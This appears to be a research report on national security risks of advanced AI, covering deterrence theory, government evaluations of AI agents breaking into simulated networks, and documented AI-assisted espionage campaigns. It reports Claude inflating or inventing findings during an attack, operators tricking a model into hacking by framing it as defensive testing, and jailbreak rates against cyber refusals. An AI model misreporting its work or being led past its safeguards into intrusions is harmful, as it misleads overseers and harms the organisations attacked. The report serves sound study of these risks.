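# National Security and International Stability Risks of Advanced AI

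## What keeps the peace between armed states, and where could AI disturb it?

Advanced AI matters to national security because it can do work that armed forces and intelligence services used to need skilled people for, such as breaking into computers, sifting sensor data, planning operations and speeding up weapons research. Some of the danger is direct, and much of that comes from attacks on computers. The rest comes from AI's possible effects on relations between states that already aim nuclear weapons at each other. To study those effects, analysts still rely largely on ideas that American strategists developed around 1960, when the unsettling new technology was the long-range missile.

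### Strategic stability

The central term is strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to rush to build more arms (arms-race stability). Governments often use the term more loosely. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) lists two wider senses, the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers and peaceful relations in general, and finds it especially hard to tell what Russian officials mean by the term. The narrow sense is more useful here because it concerns incentives, which a new technology can change. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), from the PIR Center, a Russian nuclear policy institute, still takes the narrow sense as the baseline.

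Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, explained that it depends on the weapons that would survive a first strike. If two hostile states each have 200 land-based nuclear missiles, a sensible attacker would aim at the other side's missiles first, and would then have to fear only those that were left. A state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack has a second-strike capability. Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, was responding to a journalist's remark that ten obsolete American bombers with hydrogen bombs would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. He replied that even if the bombers were dispersed and heavily sheltered, one of them would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving.

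Survival is only one of six requirements on his list. The force must also be safe and affordable in peacetime, get the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences there and destroy its targets. The order depends on nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications a state uses to decide on and order nuclear use.

A counterforce strike is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) calculated how large such a strike would have to be. Suppose that 100 surviving missiles are enough to deter, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. Firing one missile at every target then halves the defender's force. Against 200 missiles, the attacker needs slightly more than 200. Against 400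 it needs more than 800, because it must fire at every target twice, and against 800 it needs more than 2,400. In general, it needs more than N × log₂(N/100) missiles against a force of N. On these assumptions, larger arsenals on both sides are harder to disarm, so fewer weapons do not always mean more stability. Schelling thought the example too simple to be a strong argument for arms races.

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) looks to mutual suspicion to explain why either state would strike if both prefer peace. Schelling's later book gives the best-known version of the problem, in which a householder with a gun comes downstairs at night and meets a burglar with a gun. The burglar would rather leave and the householder would rather let him, but either may shoot because he fears the other is about to.

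Schelling's model gives peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack a value of h, suffering one a value of −h, and simultaneous attack a value of 0. Let p be the chance that the other side attacks through error or irrationality. Waiting is then worth (1 − p) − ph and striking is worth (1 − p)h, so waiting is better as long as p is less than 1 − h. If a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, peace holds for any p below one half, but if it is worth 0.9 as much, a one-in-ten chance of a senseless attack is enough to bring on war.

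He wanted to know whether each side's fear of attack would increase the other's. In this model it did not. Below the threshold suspicion changed nothing, and beyond it both sides attacked. Fear did escalate when he replaced the calculating players with nervous people, who become readier to shoot as they grow more frightened. It could also escalate among calculating players once they had to act on warning systems that may give false alarms, because each side's readiness to act on an alarm gives the other more to fear.

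Acton argues that the fear of being disarmed also drives arms races, but more slowly. A state with this fear can raise the alert level of its forces within hours or days, as China did in October 1969 when its defence minister feared an imminent Soviet nuclear attack. It can move existing weapons within months. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that Washington had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis. It can also spend years building submarines and mobile launchers.

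### Why defensive steps alarm the neighbours

A state's steps to protect itself, such as an arms buildup, can make other states feel less safe and lead them to respond in kind. This is called the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the classic account, uses the British navy as one example. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but that fleet could also cut off other countries' trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be a weapon of attack.

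The severity of the security dilemma depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, for a given effort on each side. Jervis separates two questions about this balance. The first is whether a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack. If it does, states can answer each other's purchases with smaller ones, and the arms race dies down. The second is whether the forces already in place do better by attacking than by waiting. If they do, a crisis is more likely to end in war. States' beliefs about this advantage matter as much as the facts. In 1914 both sides thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilisation and win quickly, and they learned only after the war began that trenches and machine guns favoured the defender.

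Defence against a large nuclear attack is generally thought impossible, but Jervis concludes that when both sides have a second-strike capability, the effect is the same as if defence were strong. Protecting the retaliatory force costs much less than threatening it, neither side has to match the other's purchases, and neither gains by going first. All of this depends on the weapons remaining hard to destroy and their commanders remaining able to reach them.

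Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, disputes the general theory. He argues that states fare worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then pay for heavy armaments and fight long, destructive wars. In Trager's account, a very strong advantage makes war likely but also smaller and quicker. The paper's historical cases range from China's Warring States to the World Wars. It is doubtful how far they apply to nuclear powers, because even a short war between them could be ruinous.

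States have often not wanted stability. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, describes how he advised President Kennedy in July 1961 to plan any use of nuclear weapons over Berlin as "a war of nerve", with detonations meant to convey risk and resolve. The United States had promised to defend West Berlin, deep inside East Germany. Such a promise requires a threat that the enemy believes, and a president whose own country is vulnerable to retaliation has trouble making one. A government with similar commitments might welcome an AI system that weakened its rival's deterrent.

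Acton agrees with the critics that politics causes wars far more than the characteristics of missiles do. He still defends the concept because, once relations have broken down for whatever reason, nobody should feel pressed to use nuclear weapons out of fear that someone else will.

### Cyber operations and the AI systems that could run them

In a cyber operation, attackers enter someone else's computers without permission in order to read, take, alter or break something. Entry often depends on a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. A zero-day is a vulnerability the software's maker does not yet know of, and an exploit is the working code or procedure that uses a vulnerability. In outline, the attackers learn about the target, gain a first foothold, extend their access towards the machines that matter, stay hidden, and finally act, sometimes months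 later.

How governments respond to a cyber intrusion depends on what the intruders do once inside. Espionage copies information and leaves the system running. In 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders had copied records on about 21.5 million people held by its personnel office. Officials pointed to China, but the United States did not treat the loss as an act of war. Governments respond to theft mostly with prosecutions and sanctions. After thieves took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, the United States brought criminal charges against a North Korean programmer. Disruption stops or damages the system itself, as when hackers cut the power to roughly 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours in December 2015. Governments may consider military retaliation for disruption, and NATO's leaders have held since 2014 that a cyber attack could lead the alliance to invoke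 its mutual-defence clause.

Cyber intrusions threaten crisis stability because spying and sabotage look much the same until the last step. A government that finds an intruder in its missile-warning network cannot easily tell whether the intruder is reading the data or preparing to disable the network. Attribution, establishing who carried out a cyber attack, may also take longer than a crisis allows.

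Until recently, the supply of skilled people limited how many such cyber operations anyone could run. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, could loosen that limit. Developers can set one up as an AI agent, which plans and carries out many steps with software tools and little human direction. A cyber operation is a chain of such steps, and testers now measure how much of the chain an agent can finish alone. A company can close the account of a customer who misuses its service, but if a model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published its parameters, anyone can run and alter a copy and nobody can recall it. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, an expert assessment summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, found that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

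### Four routes from AI to instability

The most immediate way AI could disturb the peace is by making cyber attacks cheaper and faster. If AI agents do the work of scarce experts, more states and criminal groups can afford intrusions, and governments will find more unidentified intruders in sensitive networks at dangerous moments. Some of those intruders may want a war between two other parties. Schelling credited the political scientist Arthur Lee Burns with the point that a third party could deliberately provoke such a war through an act that is hard to attribute.

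AI could also change how leaders decide in a crisis. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 article, Schelling (2005) complained that weapons had "inhumanly compressed the time available to make the most terrible decisions". *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* extends this worry to conventional war at machine speed, in which leaders who fear losing before they can think may authorise launch on warning or delegate launch authority to local commanders in advance. It also allows that faster detection of a launch could give leaders more time. AI could therefore raise or lower p, which in the 1958 problem is the chance of an attack that nobody had good reason to order.

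Threats to nuclear forces raise h, the reward for surprise. AI that fuses data from many sensors might help a state track missile submarines and mobile launchers, and a cyber attack might stop the order to retaliate from getting through. Small gains in accuracy can also greatly reduce the number of missiles an attacker needs. In Schelling's calculation, raising the odds of a hit from one in two to three in four would let about 400 missiles destroy as much of a force of 400 as 800 could before. Schelling thought each side had to search hard for a way to detect submarines but should hope that none existed. Nuclear forces may remain hard to destroy for physical reasons. For example, a mobile launcher can drive away while the strike is on its way. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that a state confident in its second-strike capability has less reason to gamble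 on automating its nuclear systems, so the temptation to automate should be greatest for weaker nuclear powers such as North Korea.

A state may fear a rival's lead in AI even if that lead has not produced a weapon. If it believes the rival's AI programme will produce a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that one state could impose its will on all others, it has a motive for a preventive attack, made now because it expects the rival to be stronger later. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to turn that motive into a form of deterrence, in which states hold back from seeking AI dominance because rivals would sabotage the attempt.

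Researchers can test cyber ability directly, but the case for the three other routes rests mainly on theory and analogy with the Cold War. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* acknowledges that evidence on the nuclear side is too limited to show whether the optimists or the pessimists are right.

### OpenAI's division of the subject

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) divide the subject differently in *AI and International Security*. They wrote it for OpenAI, which builds and sells frontier models and so has an interest in how governments see them. The paper recommends close cooperation between AI laboratories and national security officials, which would suit the company whether or not it is good policy. It draws on published research and on interviews with senior figures, many of them former US officials. It reports no experiments, and its scenarios are illustrative.

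The paper distinguishes three pathways. One concerns deterrence and the ability to project force, including cyber attack and the tracking of submarines. In a hypothetical example, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines had made its first deployment. Another pathway concerns the resources behind national power. It is an open question whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing capacity would make discoveries decisively faster.

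The remaining pathway concerns how well states understand their surroundings. Without any spying, a model might work out a protected fact from unprotected ones or rediscover a weapons principle from physics alone, a possibility the four routes leave out. Because this could happen inside a data centre that no outsider can observe, states would know less about what their rivals had learned, even as they uncovered more of each other's secrets.

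Pruet and colleagues also consider when a state that fears a rival's lead in AI would attack. They imagine two states, one of them permanently behind. If AI's benefits grow gradually with the resources put in, the lagging state loses more by attacking than by waiting. If AI's abilities jump suddenly and bring a decisive advantage, waiting may look worse than war. They place "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow fields such as computer security, between these two cases. The lagging state would have to judge which case it faced before the answer was clear, and none of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed expressed confidence that they could predict it.

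## How well can AI systems break into computers?

By December 2026 the best AI agents could take over a well-protected simulated company network with no human help, typically for a few hundred dollars. Most of the evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after their release. Its staff set models short, self-contained problems, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in one target system to retrieve a hidden string of text. They also let AI agents attempt a whole operation on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack or defence.

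Short problems are easy to score, but each covers only a small part of an attack. A cyber range also tests whether an agent can keep track of what it has learned and recover when something fails.

### Tasks and time horizons

Evaluators often compare tasks of very different difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, on this measure, that it completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives every task in a test suite an expert completion time, based on timing real experts for just over a third of the tasks and on estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's successes and failures across the suite to estimate the length of task it would complete 80 per cent of the time.

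The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was 16 minutes. This means it should solve about 80 out of 100 problems similar to those in the suite if each would take an expert 16 minutes. The model may need more or less time than the expert. Its success rate would generally be lower on problems that take experts longer.

A model that solves 80 per cent of such problems would complete an operation made up of ten of them about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰) if a single failure ended it. This estimate is too low because agents can often retry a failed step, but it shows why a good score on short tasks does not establish that a model can run an attack from start to finish.

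In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, which would multiply it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time, for the period since late 2024, had fallen to 4.7 months, which would multiply the time horizon by about 5.9 in a year. A time horizon of 16 minutes would grow to 45 minutes after a year at the slower pace and 94 minutes at the faster one. After two years it would be roughly two hours at the slower pace and nine hours at the faster one.

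The estimate is based on few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. AISI presents its curve as a description of past progress, not a forecast.

In spring 2026 the suite became too easy to measure the newest models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and they determine most of the cost of running it.) AISI keeps that limit low so that it can compare models over the years. Without it, success rates are too high to calculate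 a time horizon. Both models were well ahead of the 4.7-month trend, but AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first two ranges were small networks with no active defenders, and the agent began with a foothold inside. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Cooling Tower simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs physical machinery.

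*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the oldest, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps, more than two thirds of the total. The researchers estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and another 8 for the rest, which are fewer but harder. Later reports raised the estimate for the whole scenario from 14 hours to about 20. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and none completed more than three.

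The same tests showed that an attacker can get better results by paying for more tokens. Performance rose steadily each time the token budget was multiplied and had not levelled off at 100 million tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent and required no technical skill from the person running the model.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave a limited group of security researchers access to it. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. AISI concluded at the time that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security, and said AISI still had to test models against hardened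 and actively defended networks.

Anthropic then supplied a newer version of the same model. The newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to tell how much of the rise from three to six on The Last Ones was luck, but the success on Cooling Tower was a clear change from February. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one company's models. By August, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concluded that the gains were also no longer confined to a small set of closed models, at least against weakly defended networks.

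Industrial systems have since become less of an obstacle. In October 2026 the American contractor Booz Allen reported on tests in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when something blocked them and moved physical equipment. In one case they went from a compromised machine at the network's edge to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

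AISI also ran an experiment outside the ranges, on a cloud computing set-up where an ordinary user should not have been able to reach other users' data. One frontier model found a chain of five independent steps that made this possible, using less than £150 of tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

### How large a step was Mythos?

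Along with Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gives organisations up to $100 million worth of access to its models to secure important software. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating the danger, and AI companies' launch announcements also help attract customers and investors. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin was "50/50" on whether they had been, although he had helped raise the alarm a few days after the launch.

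The most thorough public review is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It treats finding a vulnerability separately from building an exploit for a known one because the evidence for the two is so different.

Epoch combined about fifteen public and private benchmarks into a single index for exploits. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. These intervals overlap, so the evidence that both models beat the trend is stronger than the evidence that Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by a wide margin. Epoch also found that evaluators disagreed partly because some had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had received a much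 stronger one.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for an enormous amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, very heavily checked software for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on the code, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding vulnerabilities than those tools.

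Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits. It also concluded that the model was perhaps as good as an elite researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at this. Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. These conclusions seem right given the evidence available in June. A model that can build a working exploit can also check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves a great deal of time for the people who sort through its findings.

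In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), also from June, the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab tested models on an open set of ranges it had built and concluded that the models were "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". They exploited real flaws in websites, made progress through company-like networks and found some vulnerabilities the researchers hadn't known about. But they also overlooked possible ways in, got very different results from one run to the next, struggled with long chains of steps after the first break-in and left warning signs for defenders.

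GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI unveiled on 3 September 2026, made much of this argument out of date. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. On a set of simulated operations, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 per cent. Mythos Preview had scored 29 per cent on the same benchmark, according to figures collected by Epoch. Irregular also asked the models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, which comes closer to the ability that Epoch had been unable to measure. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the challenges that Irregular rated easy, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the ratings are evidently rough. Neither model solved any challenge in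 the top category, "Elite".

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a range that it expected to stay difficult for some time. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In the earlier ranges, the designers deliberately left a route for the agent to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), they left none in Zero Energy so that they could test whether models would discover a way through by themselves.

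The American security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research zones, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that automatically blocks attacks on individual machines. The agents had to gain administrative control of the research zone and received no guidance beyond that objective.

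GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra's result is strong evidence that it usually succeeds, but does not prove that it always will. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

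Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The cost of a typical solution therefore fell by about 60 per cent in the roughly eleven weeks between the unveiling of GPT-6 Astra and the publication of OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra. Press reports gave more attention to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to that run, but the median run took almost three times as long.

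The models' methods surprised the testers as much as their success rate did. AISI had seen models apply known techniques on its earlier ranges, but on Zero Energy both Astra models treated the network as a research problem. They formed hypotheses about how its defences worked, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems and built their own tools. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the outcome as a rapid advance since April. The NCSC went further, titling its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

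### Limits of the test

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. Its results therefore show what the models can do, and the released versions should give the public much less help with hacking.

The network had automatic protection, but no security team or AI system to notice an intruder and shut it out. This may be the most important gap, because a run of 15 hours would give an alert team a long time to react. *AgentCyberRange* found that earlier models left warning signs, and *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that in March 2026 the NCSC still judged AI attacks to be fairly easy to detect. AISI did not measure whether the Astra models are harder to detect. It also did not test whether they could keep their access or use it to do serious damage.

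A configuration mistake also helped the models by letting them reach more of the internal systems at the start than the designers intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). They still had no login credentials, but in effect they began as an attacker who already has a foothold. The test is therefore better evidence of what an agent can do inside a network than of how well it can break in from outside. AISI will test the two starting points separately in the next version.

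The simulation was also smaller and simpler than most real networks. It had no cloud services, no employees and none of the forgotten old machines that companies accumulate. Without careless users and old machines, the agent had fewer ways in, which made the task harder, but it also had less to search, which made it easier. AISI also had to turn off some built-in Windows protections that did not work well inside the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

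Even so, the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, so the test did not show at what point they would fail. They worked without internet access or human guidance. AISI expects that a human guide, a larger budget or better supporting software could improve their results. This is plausible, because it had earlier found that performance kept rising up to 100 million tokens.

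These results are a floor only for networks like Zero Energy, where the models have the same head start and nobody is watching. The models may succeed less often against a large company with a good security team. Real attacks also do not yet look like Zero Energy. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

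### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its own models for dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, in which "Critical" is the highest level. According to a summary by Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, a model reaches this level in computer security if it can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance. One criterion is that the model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal.

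GPT-6 Astra was the first model to receive the rating. In documentation published on 17 November, OpenAI gave the same rating to both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and the cheaper Sol. A company's rating of its own product is weak evidence by itself, and a frightening rating can serve as advertising. This rating also has independent support from AISI, a government body. Thesis9 reports that AISI considers its results consistent with the rating, and Zero Energy closely matches the criterion about high-level goals. AISI did not test GPT-6.2 Sol, so its support applies most directly to the Astra models.

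The rating describes what a model could do without safeguards, so the risk to the public also depends on how well OpenAI's safeguards work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a determined attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. In practice the attempts are not independent, and OpenAI watches for repeated attempts. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. It offers a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 only to approved security professionals, whose use it monitors.

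### AI and encryption

AI could also expose secrets without breaking into any computer. Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. If AI discovered an easier way to solve one of them, an eavesdropper could potentially read messages he had intercepted. Computers also use such problems to verify who sent a message or software update, so the same discovery might make forgery possible.

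On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had made discoveries of this kind. The three bodies were the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the Office of the National Cyber Director. In a joint statement quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), they warned that the discoveries "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" but said they did not amount to "an immediate and widespread threat". The newsletter article *NSA and Tech Giants Urge Rapid Encryption Upgrades After Undisclosed AI Discoveries* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that the agencies also said advanced models had solved open mathematical problems with implications for cryptography.

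The NSA sounded more urgent in its own statement, calling the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). It told the operators of the government's most sensitive classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Those computers could in theory break many older encryption methods. Radar Digital's *NSA warns of AI threat to current cryptography* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and six other technology companies supported a faster move.

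A discovery may weaken an encryption method without yet making it practical to break, but an adversary can copy encrypted data now in case it can be decrypted later. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the NSA believes adversaries are already doing this. New encryption would not protect the data they have already taken, so secrets that must be kept for decades are at risk even if nobody can read them today.

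The agencies have not disclosed which methods the discoveries affect, how much easier an attack has become or whether anyone has carried one out. The NSA also told operators to remove several older encryption methods, some of which websites still use widely. The government had not approved those methods for its own use, so their presence on the list does not show that AI has weakened them. The NSA's advice to adopt post-quantum methods suggests that it still trusts them.

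Wheatley (2026) reported on 6 December, in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, that the agency had told AI laboratories to stop this research while it considered tighter restrictions. A halt would slow the companies that had disclosed their discoveries but would not directly affect laboratories in other countries. There is no public information on whether any of those laboratories has found the same results.

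## What have AI-run attacks done to real targets?

So far, attackers who use AI agents have mostly stolen things, including passwords, personal records and company secrets. The agents have let them work faster and attack more targets at once. None of the well-documented cases involved wrecked equipment or injured people.

The evidence on real attacks is weaker than the evidence from AISI's tests, where the institute set up the network and could see what the agent did. Evidence on real attacks comes mainly from AI companies that monitor their own services, security companies that have recovered attackers' files, and officials who speak to reporters anonymously. Victims rarely confirm anything beyond the fact that an incident happened.

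### The campaign Anthropic reported in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. In the ten days after the discovery, it closed the group's accounts and notified the authorities and the affected organisations.

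Human operators chose the targets and misled Claude into treating the work as defensive security testing. Several copies of the model then surveyed the networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators approved the move from surveying to attacking, the use of stolen login details, and the final choice of what to copy. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the volume and pattern of requests, which reached several per second.

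For example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting one vulnerability, and a person spent two to ten minutes on it. Extracting data from one database took two to six hours of Claude's time and 5 to 20 minutes of a person's. The human share of the time in these examples was about 1 to 14 per cent. The human time included the decisions to go ahead, so the percentage shows how much labour the group saved but does not measure how much control it gave up.

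Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This is probably less of an obstacle now, because GPT-6.2 Astra finished Zero Energy every time, and an agent that regularly mistook invented passwords for real ones would have had trouble doing that.

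The intruders took user credentials, system configurations and sensitive operational data. They apparently passed their access on to other teams, which is typical of long-term espionage, and Anthropic reported no sabotage. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, with "high confidence" according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic's public account names no victims and does not explain the evidence for the attribution, so outsiders cannot check it. Because the model ran on its own service, Anthropic was well placed to see what the model did, but much less able to see who was giving the orders.

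### Campaigns in which AI assisted human hackers

Other attackers relied on AI less heavily. As of March 2026, Microsoft had not seen attackers using AI agents on a large scale, according to CyberScoop, but there were already individual cases. The security company Trend Micro found that a group it tracks as SHADOW-AETHER-040 broke into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. An AI agent supported the group from the first break-in to its spread through the networks, and in some cases the group stole data. Trend Micro's account draws on leaked conversations, which are better evidence of what the agent did than guesses based on the traffic it generated.

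In June 2026, researchers at Hunt.io, another security company, found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held exploits, the hackers' logs and victims' source code. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) summarises the findings at second hand. The hackers used Claude Code and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to adapt exploits, find ways past defences and produce fake web pages. They took employee data from a Thai government system, and credentials and code from an Afghan system for citizens' complaints. They also attacked a chemical manufacturer and a telecommunications company in Taiwan, and financial firms in Europe, Australia and Asia. The summary calls the operation "consistent with" hackers based in China. This is weak attribution, because customers from anywhere can use servers in Hong Kong.

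The Romanian security company Bitdefender described an even smaller role for AI in SilkParasite, an espionage campaign that had run for nearly a year against governments in Central Asia. *China's 'SilkParasite' espionage operation targeting Central Asia with AI-assisted malware* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers used seven malicious programs, five of them previously unknown, and that Bitdefender counted 65 infections with the most widely used one. AI had written two of the emails that lured victims, and leftover placeholder text suggested that it had helped write the programs too. Bitdefender nevertheless concluded that capable people did the engineering and used AI to move faster. It linked the campaign to China through similarities with another group's software and internet addresses belonging to Chinese telecommunications companies. This evidence is firmer than Hunt.io's but still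 circumstantial.

Bitdefender expects skilled groups to adopt AI selectively and to avoid using it for work where mediocre output might expose them. If so, the most heavily automated attacks may not come from the most dangerous attackers.

### Taiwan, July 2026

Over four days in early July 2026, a team of AI agents broke into government systems in Asia. Dream, an Israeli security company, recovered the agents' working files and published its reconstruction on 12 August. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT reports that the 1,395 files documented 12 waves of attack by agents labelled A to Q, with up to eight working at once. It also reports that the agents mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts, copied at least 2,564 personnel records and gained lasting access.

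The newsletter also describes one agent checking whether another's findings were real, and a third looking for new techniques when the first approach failed. In the campaign Anthropic uncovered, people did the checking. If the description is accurate, attackers had automated some of the checking for invented findings in less than a year.

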